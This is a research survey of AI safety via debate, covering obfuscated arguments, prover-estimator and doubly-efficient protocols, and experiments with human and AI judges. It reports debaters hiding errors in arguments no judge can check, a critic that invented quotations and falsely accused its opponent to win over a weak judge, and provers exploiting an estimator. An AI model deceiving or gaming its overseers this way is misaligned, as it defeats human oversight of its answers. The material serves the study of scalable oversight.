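The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so this problem doesn't arise. Such a debater could factor RSA-2048 or check all 1,024 statements. Barnes and Christiano never expected real AI systems to have that power. They hoped a trained model would represent problems in clever ways, letting it solve questions whose full explanation would be impossibly long for a person. In a debate, it would need to explain only the disputed parts.

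They came to think this was too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater can verify with that power. For debaters limited to polynomial time, this reduces the class of questions from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, where the whole argument is short enough to write down. Debate could still help with arguments that are too long for an unaided person, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

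Barnes and Christiano think this matters outside complexity theory. A human expert can often be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

An AI model's knowledge may be similar. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked well throughout training. In principle, the model could defend the rule by saying how well it worked on each half of the training data and letting its opponent dispute one half, as in the eight-number game. But an efficient model won't have recorded how the rule did on every example, so neither debater would know which half to dispute.

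Li and colleagues show that new rules alone can't solve this problem. They consider protocols that use human judgement as a "black box", meaning that the debaters can ask for verdicts on particular claims but can't rely on any pattern in how people reach them. If every claim is best broken down into two parts that must both be true, finding an error ten levels down takes on the order of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, queries. Theoretical work on debate has generally treated human judgement this way, and Li and colleagues conclude that further progress will require dropping the assumption.

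Some arguments are much easier to check because they don't depend on every step. Li and colleagues imagine a debater who supports a claim by saying that most of the 99 papers on a subject agree with it. If the debater says that 66 papers agree but fewer than half really do, the debater must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one at random has about a one-in-four chance of exposing an error. If the debater says that only 50 agree, one false statement could be enough to create the majority, and a random check would find it only 2% of the time.

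Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough or robust enough for random checks to find a flaw. They believed such arguments can't justify many important decisions. To supervise AI systems that make those decisions, people would need to find a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate errors, or have some reason to trust what the models learned from their training data.

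### Could the debaters argue about the argument itself?

One commenter on the post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether its opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but thought the debater might struggle to defend its reasons for suspicion. A physicist who has solved many problems might feel that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner, without being able to prove it to a judge. Debate probably works badly for knowledge that comes from noticing patterns instead of reasoning step by step.

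The judge may be even less able to tell whether an argument is flawed. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look fishy because it avoided an easier approach based on energy. If the subject were quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

The honest debater could also try to show that its opponent would have found an error in its argument if there were one. This might work for the proof about RSA-2048. But with a physics argument, the honest debater may not know whether its opponent would have found an error, or may know only from experience that it can't explain to the judge.

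Another commenter's suggestion, that both debaters first write out their whole arguments, works only if the arguments are short enough. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI programmer who would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If the developers can check every step, they may not need a debate, because they could have a model trained to imitate a human judge check both arguments.

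These replies all assume that the debaters know roughly the same things. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the dishonest debater knows where the flaw is but its opponent doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes two similar debaters, such as copies of one model. A much stronger debater could use arguments that its opponent couldn't answer. The dishonest debater would then know of an error it could concede but still have no reason to reveal it.

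### Do debaters really argue like this?

Irving and others had already pointed out that debate might fail when the best strategy takes too much computation. Barnes and Christiano observed that people could often create this situation in ordinary language. They gave examples from both free-text and structured debates. In free text, however, dishonest debaters had so many other ways to cause confusion that it was unclear how much obfuscation helped them.

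The evidence that debaters could make arguments with flaws this hard to find was mostly informal. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team hadn't robustly shown it in experiments. The researchers had made up a number of arguments, "eyeballed them", and concluded that someone who practised would get good at it. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes said they hadn't done so systematically, and added that AI models might be better at this strategy than people.

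*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes the stronger claim that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the OpenAI work, which suggests that debaters in some settings are likely to end up using it. But the OpenAI debaters were people deliberately looking for ways to win with wrong answers, so their debates are weak evidence about what AI systems will learn in training.

By 2025, Barnes was less sure that the problem was general, and wrote in the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the recipe might not work for arbitrary claims. Barnes added that the honest debaters at OpenAI might have used the wrong tactics, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, so that one mistake didn't ruin the whole argument. But Barnes still thought it was easy to find things a model might have learned without having a compact and robust argument for them.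 Christiano's example is a model that has learned to translate a language without being shown any translations.

Irving replied that later experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem, so their failure to find it isn't reassuring. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the proof and the judge would not. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest debater would have to rely on its sense of which proof was more natural. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats obfuscated arguments as an open problem, because an honest debater facing one can do no better than guess.

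AI debaters trained in 2026 have so far used cruder tactics than obfuscated arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its solutions in front of a weaker AI judge. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped and to quibble about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic often made up quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. Unlike the flaw in an obfuscated argument, a made-up quotation is a definite error that an opponent can identify and the critic can concede.

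The experiment gave the debaters little opportunity to obfuscate. The solver wrote out its solution in full, the critic had at most 150 words, and there was no recursion. A debater also has no reason to learn elaborate ways to hide errors if simple bluffs already fool the judge. Obfuscation might become more useful against judges who can see through those bluffs, but Kenton and colleagues did not test such judges.

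In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained debaters under a protocol designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. One model makes claims, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The models either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information. But the experiments used questions about stories and a language model with only about a billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about whether a much stronger model would learn to hide errors in a long technical argument.

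## Can probability estimates replace conceding or denying?

A debater who knows that an argument contains an error, but not where, can't honestly accept every step or reject any particular one. It can still estimate how likely each step is to be wrong. Some newer forms of debate use these estimates so that neither side has to concede a point or find the flaw.

### When the whole argument is in writing

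The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed how an honest debater could win with much less, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If working out the answer takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is.

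The simplest version works like the logic-gate protocol, in which the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. Extra computing power doesn't help Alice hide an error, because she has to write out every step and Bob can check them one at a time.

People don't always agree on whether a step is right, so another version of debate uses probabilities. Suppose the debaters are reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob disagrees with the estimate, he stops the debate and the judge asks human raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins. The honest debater wins at least 60% of these debates. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the verdict more reliable.

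Small errors in the estimates can add up over a long argument, so the guarantee depends on a number K that measures how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If the probability behind every human judgement shifts by 1 percentage point, the probability of the final result may shift by up to K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, although proofs like this are rarely written to keep such constants small.

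Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up recursion. One debater, Alice, has to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time, which rules out answers a model reaches by a computation with no such written form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also left open what happens when human judges are consistently wrong about some questions.

### Twenty sets of accounts

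*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* brings recursion back, with different jobs for the two debaters. Alice is the *prover*, who makes a claim and argues for it. Bob is the *estimator*, who says how likely her claims are to be true. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim at issue is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into smaller ones.
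3. Bob gives a probability for each smaller claim. His estimates can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. That claim becomes the subject of the next round. The debate continues until it reaches a claim the judge can decide directly.

In this version Alice chooses which claim to dispute, whereas in earlier versions of recursive debate Bob had to choose, so he needed to know where the error was.

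Suppose Alice says that a company's profit figure is right because the accounts of all 20 branches are right. Both she and her opponent, Bob, can tell from the bank balance that the figure is wrong. Exactly one branch has made an error, but neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to guess the branch. In 19 debates out of 20, the judge would find nothing wrong with the accounts he picked, and Alice would win.

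As the estimator, Bob gives the profit figure a 0% chance of being right and each branch's accounts a 95% chance. These numbers are consistent because his estimate for one branch can depend on whether the others are right. If the first 19 branches are right, he gives the last one a 0% chance.

Alice now has to pick a branch where 95% is the wrong estimate. Suppose she picks one and says that 95% is too low. If the judge finds that the accounts are right, she gains 0.05 points, and if they are wrong, she loses 0.95. On average she gets

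0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.

She would also average zero if she said that 95% is too high. She can keep insisting that the profit figure is right, but this earns her nothing. Bob hasn't conceded anything, and he still doesn't know which branch made the error.

The result is different if Alice knows which branch is wrong and Bob doesn't. She can pick that branch, say that 95% is too high, and gain 0.95 points for exposing the flaw in her own argument, even though her original answer was false. So Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows. One way to arrange this is to use similar models for both debaters. Another, which Irving suggested in a comment on his post with Brown-Cohen, is to let Bob see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given.

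### How the scoring catches a dishonest estimator

Bob could try to reject everything Alice says. To prevent this, the protocol checks whether his estimates agree with each other. After Bob has given his estimates for the smaller claims, a computer draws "true" or "false" for each one with those probabilities and works out whether the larger claim would follow. Alice's score for the round is

rᵏ × a × (result − p).

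Here p is Bob's earlier estimate for the larger claim, and the result is 1 if that claim comes out true and 0 if false. The value of a is +1 if Alice said p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's.

The rounds count down to k = 0 and r is less than 1, so each round is worth more than the one before. Alice can also earn a small reward of r^(d+1) at the start, where d is the number of times the debate breaks claims down. The more Bob's first estimate favours her answer, the more likely she is to earn this reward.

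Suppose Bob gives a true claim a 0% chance and then gives honest estimates for its parts. The parts imply that the claim is true, so Alice gains points for saying that 0% was too low. If Bob gives dishonest estimates for the parts too, Alice can pick the worst one and continue from there. Eventually he either contradicts himself or faces the judge, and Alice gains more in that round than she has lost so far.

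This works only if Bob has to be substantially wrong about at least one part. If the accounts of all 20 branches are right, he can give the same estimates as before, 0% for the profit figure and 95% for each branch. He is completely wrong about the profit figure but only 5 percentage points off on any branch, so an honest Alice gains 0.05 points in the last round.

### Stable and unstable arguments

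To rule this out, the theory assumes that the honest prover can find a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, when Bob's overall estimates for the parts are off by at most ε, the probability of a wrong result for the whole is at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ makes it harder for small errors to overturn the conclusion.

The argument about the accounts has ρ = 20, because errors of 5% in every estimate are enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. Suppose Alice says a drug works because most of nine trials found that it does, and six of them did. Bob has to doubt at least two of those six trials at a time to remove the majority. If he spreads the doubt evenly, he gives each of the six a 67% chance of having found that the drug works, which is off by a third, so ρ = 3.

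The corrected proof sets r to 1/ρ. If the designers choose rules for ρ = 3 and the debate breaks the claim down once, Alice's average scores are:

| Alice's argument | Bob's estimates | Alice's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Most of nine trials support the drug, and six do | All correct | 0.11 |
| Most of nine trials support the drug, and six do | 0% for the drug, 67% for each of the six trials | 0.33 |
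| All 20 accounts are right, and they are | All correct | 0.11 |
| All 20 accounts are right, and they are | 0% for the profit figure, 95% for each branch | 0.05 |
| All 20 accounts are right, but one is wrong | 0% for the profit figure, 95% for each branch | 0 |

Bob wants Alice's score to be low, so he should be honest about the drug. But he does better by rejecting the true profit figure than by accepting it. The protocol allows this drawback because both debaters may be unable to tell a long, correct argument from one with a hidden error. According to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol gives no answer when an argument is not stable. This makes it less useful but doesn't lead it to approve a false answer.

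Barnes commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the new protocol didn't seem to solve the examples in the 2020 report. Barnes wrote that people could always have stayed safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the original difficulty was accepting the honest ones among them. Barnes also pointed out that the protocol excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof where every step has to be right.

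Breaking such a proof into pairs of smaller claims lowers ρ to 2 in each round, but the total sensitivity doubles with every round, so this takes almost as much work as checking every step.

Independent evidence can make an argument more stable. A programmer, for example, can supply enough tests that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. But the judge has to know that the evidence is independent. Nine drug trials that all relied on the same faulty equipment might count for little more than one. For mathematics, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring proofs written in Lean, which a computer can check, and using estimates only for less precise claims.

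### What the guarantee leaves to training

If Alice answers honestly, knows the answer to every smaller claim and has a ρ-stable argument, she can get an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If she answers some questions wrongly, Bob has a strategy that can hold her average to roughly that minimum times the share she gets right, so if she is right 80% of the time, she would get at most about 80% of it. This second result holds even if her arguments aren't stable.

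However, the right estimates for Bob may depend on how Alice plays. The theory uses a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then finds his best response. In training, this means updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. If the debaters reach such an equilibrium and the other assumptions hold, Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly.

The proof constructs Bob step by step. He starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If Alice can tell his estimates from the truth, he adjusts them to remove the difference she found, and repeats this until she has no useful way left to tell them apart. Nobody can run this procedure, because every adjustment requires knowing the correct answers. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him.

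The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each round. Twenty sets of accounts can be right or wrong in more than a million combinations, so the theory works best with only a few claims at a time. UK AISI lists reducing the estimator's computation as an open problem.

The main theorem in the 2025 version of the paper had an error. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it in 2026. The original definition of stability limited Bob's errors given the answers to earlier claims, while the corrected one limits his overall error for each claim. These errors can be very different. In the example, the last branch's accounts have a 95% chance of being right overall, but no chance if the other 19 branches' accounts are right.

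A judge with a consistent bias could also cause problems. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, imagined people who always consider negative-sounding claims improbable. Alice could word her claims so that the judge's opinions contradict each other. Bob would then have to disagree with either the judge or himself, and would lose points either way. Irving agreed that this was a big issue, and said that some protocols might withstand certain kinds of consistent error.

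### Random checks instead of estimates

A later protocol by Li and colleagues works for the same class of stable problems but doesn't require Bob to estimate anything. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above the agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that claim until the judge can decide it.

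With a limit of ρ = 3, Alice would lose if she used the argument about the 20 accounts, even if all 20 were right. In the drug example, she would have to name the six trials that she says support the drug. If most of the nine trials don't support it, she is wrong about at least two of the six, so picking one of the six at random has at least a one-in-three chance of finding a false claim.

Bob now only needs to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her claims. He no longer has to know which of them are true or adapt to her strategy. An honest Alice still needs a stable argument and the right answer to every claim in it. A dishonest Alice can deny that anything is wrong, but her denial doesn't change which claim Bob picks or what the judge finds.

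A dishonest Alice will usually survive a single debate. With five rounds and ρ = 4, Bob is guaranteed only about a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching her. But an honest Alice never loses, so one loss is enough to reject Alice's answer. About 3,000 repetitions raise the chance of catching a dishonest Alice at least once to 95%. By comparison, if each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean looking at about 9.5 billion claims.

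The guarantee is also stronger than in prover-estimator debate, because it applies to every question rather than to an average over many. Li and colleagues expect debaters to learn honest play more easily when it is the best strategy against any opponent, but they did not train any models to test this.

Since Bob mostly makes random checks, the judge may not need him. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prove in *How to Avoid Debate* that, for some computations, a single AI system can convince a judge without an opponent. The computation has to give the same result even if a small share of the human judgements in it change. This removes the need for two equally capable models, one of them honest. But the whole computation has to be specified in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice break down her argument as the debate proceeds.

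### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tested whether language models could learn prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover had to defend a claim that a particular answer was correct. Two stronger language models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, acted as the judge, checking the final claims several times and taking a majority vote.

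In the main experiment, the prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with a billion parameters. Training lasted up to 100 rounds, each with three debates about each question. The researchers updated the estimator every round to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's answers. They updated the prover with reinforcement learning only every fifth round, at most 20 times.

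The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Larger models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters didn't solve the problem. The 8-billion-parameter model trained for four days, completing 120 rounds, but its prover's reward stayed near zero and its estimates remained erratic.

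In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's first smaller claim misrepresented the answer it was defending, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the passage. These debaters were too incoherent to show whether the rules would have stopped a capable liar.

The paper's abstract reports two failures, uninformative play and exploitation of the estimator. These results fit the first better, because a prover that barely changed during training can't have learned much about exploiting its opponent.

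Guan and Hou say the results do not refute the protocol, but they attribute the failure to a basic mismatch between its incentives and what models learn in training, not just to the models' size. The experiment only weakly supports that explanation. The estimator learned directly from the judge's answers to the smaller claims, which is more help than it would get in the theoretical game, and it still didn't improve much, so the debate's payoffs can't have caused that failure. Small models, unreliable verdicts or incoherent claims could each have caused it, and the experiment didn't separate them.

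The experiment also didn't test whether the protocol solves the problem it was designed for. Guan and Hou kept the debates short to save computing power and didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden errors. They suggest first making the judge's verdicts reliable and separately training an accurate estimator, then letting the prover learn against the estimator.

Training could remain difficult even with better models. With ρ = 4 and five rounds of breaking down claims, the honest prover's guaranteed average score is 1/4,096 of a point, but a single debate can move its score by almost a point in either direction. Detecting the advantage of honesty during training might therefore take thousands of debates, even if both debaters understood the rules perfectly.

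## Do judges find the truth when AI debaters may not concede?

Guan and Hou's debaters were too incoherent to test an elaborate set of rules. Researchers have learned more from capable models debating under simple rules. These rules usually assign each debater a side and require it to keep that side until the end. In a recent example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, every debater's prompt includes the instruction "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement."

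### Denying that Concorde was possible

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as quantum computers, black holes and supersonic aircraft. One statement in each pair was true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for a different statement in three turns of up to 100 words. They wrote each round at the same time, so neither could see the other's latest argument before finishing its own.

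One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false alternative was that the government funded some exploratory research but lost interest after deciding the idea wasn't viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde, a British-French airliner, began carrying passengers in 1976. The opposing debater argued that nobody had a reliable supersonic airliner, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

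The opponent couldn't have conceded in the next round either, because its prompt also required every argument to fit the broader claim that humans have never built a reliable supersonic aircraft, even if the model had information to the contrary. The researchers added this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have started saying the same thing in different words. Michael and colleagues had at least let GPT-4 concede smaller claims.

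Each human judge chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The study kept responses from 507 people in five experiments, but its main result for debate comes from 92 of them.

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
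| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

Of the judges who read debates, 23 changed their answer, and 19 of them changed it to the right one. Guessing again wouldn't explain that, though it could have raised the judges' accuracy a little because it started below 50%. The comparison with consultancy is weaker evidence because the two groups finished about nine percentage points apart, which could easily happen by chance with so few people.

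Judges also had trouble giving up a mistaken view of the whole topic. Among those who began with such a view, for example that supersonic aircraft had never worked, accuracy rose from 20% to only 44% after they read three rounds of argument.

None of the experiments let a debater or consultant concede, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the ban. Judges might have done better if the dishonest debater had been free to admit that Concorde flew, or worse if honest debaters had conceded points they should have defended. Researchers would need to run the same debates with and without the ban to find out. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) belongs to a line of work in which debaters may change sides, but it also makes them collaborate.

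### The same debates with AI judges

The researchers gave the debates to AI judges as well. Most of these already knew many of the answers.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
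| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly missed significance. It did no better with a consultant, where its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The smallest models' verdicts seem to have depended more on the order of the arguments than on their content. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Judges like these can be wrong even when the dishonest debater denies nothing, because reordering the same arguments can change the verdict.

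To imitate people with existing opinions, the researchers also told AI judges what to believe about each topic. The debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 86.4% to 99.5% when it started with the true belief and lowered it from 16.7% to 5.6% when it started with the false one. The same debates reinforced whichever belief it was given. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answers more readily, and its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with the false belief.

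These results are hard to interpret because the prompts told judges to answer from the assigned belief but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that some of the differences may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

### When the judges concede to each other

Although the debaters couldn't concede, the judges could change their answers. In another experiment, panels of AI judges read a debate and then discussed it for three rounds. The researchers gave some members of each panel the true belief and others the false one, then recorded who changed their answer.

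| Panel | Minority judges with the true belief who gave up the right answer | Minority judges with the false belief who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even though the ones who were right had started the discussion more confident. The difference in the three-judge panels may be due to chance, but the contrast between identical and mixed panels of seven was clear. The mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the variety of models may not be what helped.

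Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy. When two of the three judges had the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% after the debate to 81.9% after the discussion.

Small groups of human judges didn't behave this way. They were right 63.0% of the time before discussing a debate and 62.2% afterwards, though they became more confident. The AI panels' results are a reason to be wary of concessions in general, because a model that gives way whenever others disagree will also abandon true claims.

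### Claims that people already have views on

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about. Of the judges, 34 held mainstream views and 34 were sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing scientific sources, and the judge could question them.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy by about 7 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by about 1. Most of debate's advantage came from mainstream judges, whose accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with a consultant. Sceptics were 69.0% accurate after debates and 64.3% after consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

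When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge switched about half the time. Among mainstream judges, 22.9% of all consultancies ended with a change from right to wrong, compared with 8.6% of debates. In a debate, the opponent can prevent such a change by telling the judge what is wrong with the false argument, even if the other debater never concedes.

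Judges also had a better sense of how likely they were to be right after debates than after consultancies. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

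### A text that only the debaters can see

The most encouraging early results came from debates about stories the judge couldn't read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of stories as the human experiments at New York University. Its AI debaters had three rounds to defend assigned answers, and a program marked every quotation that matched the story word for word.

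| Help for the judge | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This raised judge accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. In debates, the change helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. These debaters had not been trained to debate, and training them to win raises other problems.

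A verified quotation does much the same job as a revealed pixel in the 2018 experiment, so the judge often doesn't need an admission.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. But debate reliably beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and results on other tasks were mixed.

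Debate probably succeeds with hidden texts partly because it gives the judge missing information. A judge that can't read the story starts near 50% and learns something from almost any honest quotation. But when the judge can already see a mathematics problem, it may solve it without help, and two confident opponents may only confuse it. The paper that used the supersonic example offers a similar explanation for its disappointing results with AI judges, most of which already had the relevant facts from training.

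Hidden-text experiments are therefore a poor guide to disputes like the one about the iceberg's displacement, where a concession from the losing debater would be more useful.

### Are the replies doing anything?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debates where the judge could see the whole problem. One model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic then decided whether it agreed with the solution. After two more rounds of argument, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree at the start, which amounts to conceding in advance, but neither side could change position later.

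In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems and scored judges with macro-F1. This measure averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, with a maximum of 1. A judge that approves everything scores poorly even if most solutions are correct.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate | Full consultancy |
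|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
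| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight cases. But the judge did noticeably better with a debate than with the solution alone in only four. For gpt-oss on mathematics problems, debate compared well with consultancy mainly because the consultant's explanations made the judge do worse.

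Nearly all of the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening. In the three cases where debate helped with code or logic, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later replies 94% to 99% of the time. Debaters could deny a lost point only in those replies, so how they behaved once they were losing made little difference in these experiments.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped with code and logic only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Among its correct verdicts, it had checked the solution for itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

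Even the better judges may have relied too much on the critic. The stronger Qwen judge was correct in 88% of cases when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were largely accepting the critic's opinion without scrutiny. If so, a critic that confidently defended a mistake would often have won.

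A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments said this sounded more like a "scaffolded grader", a model that marks answers with some help, than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial, since their critics could agree with correct solutions and both sides could win. The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 exaggerated the benefit of debate. On plain accuracy, the three clearest improvements in code and logic were 8 to 11 percentage points, which is smaller than the differences in the table but still well beyond chance.

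Replies might matter more when each debater gains only if the other loses, or when the judge can't check the opening objection. A programmer can run a critic's counterexample, but a judge who doesn't understand the iceberg puzzle has to wait for the other side's answer.

### Arguing for something the model doesn't believe

Another difficulty is that a debater assigned to defend a false statement isn't necessarily lying, because it may believe the statement. Carro, Mester and colleagues tried to separate lying from sincere argument in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), using 145 questions without an agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They first asked four models for their views several times, and kept only questions on which each model was consistent. The models then debated both sides in front of a weaker AI judge, and again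 were not allowed to concede.

All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they had said they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But one of their questions was whether a judge should take a bribe to free a guilty defendant, and a debater who has to defend the bribe has a weak case whatever it believes. The AI judge may also have shared many of the debaters' opinions, since it chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time regardless of who was arguing.

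When another model compared individual arguments, it usually rated those against the debater's own belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. These arguments also attacked the opponent more. A judge who went by the quality of the writing could therefore have favoured the debater arguing insincerely.

In some of the debates, the models took turns instead of writing simultaneously. The debater who spoke second won more than half the time in all six pairings of models, and in five of them the advantage was too large to be chance. This fits Demski's theoretical concern about the advantage of the last word. But the judge may have given more weight to whatever it had read most recently, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

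Having both sides write at the same time removes this advantage, but each debater's last speech then goes unanswered. Judges can also still favour an argument because of where it appears on the page. Llama and Gemma favoured the first argument in simultaneous debates, so experimenters have to show the judge every debate in both orders.

### Both sides expect to win

Even if debaters were allowed to concede, they would still have to recognise when they were losing. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested this in 60 debates about public policy between ten language models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning.

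| Debate | After the opening | After the rebuttal | After the closing speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
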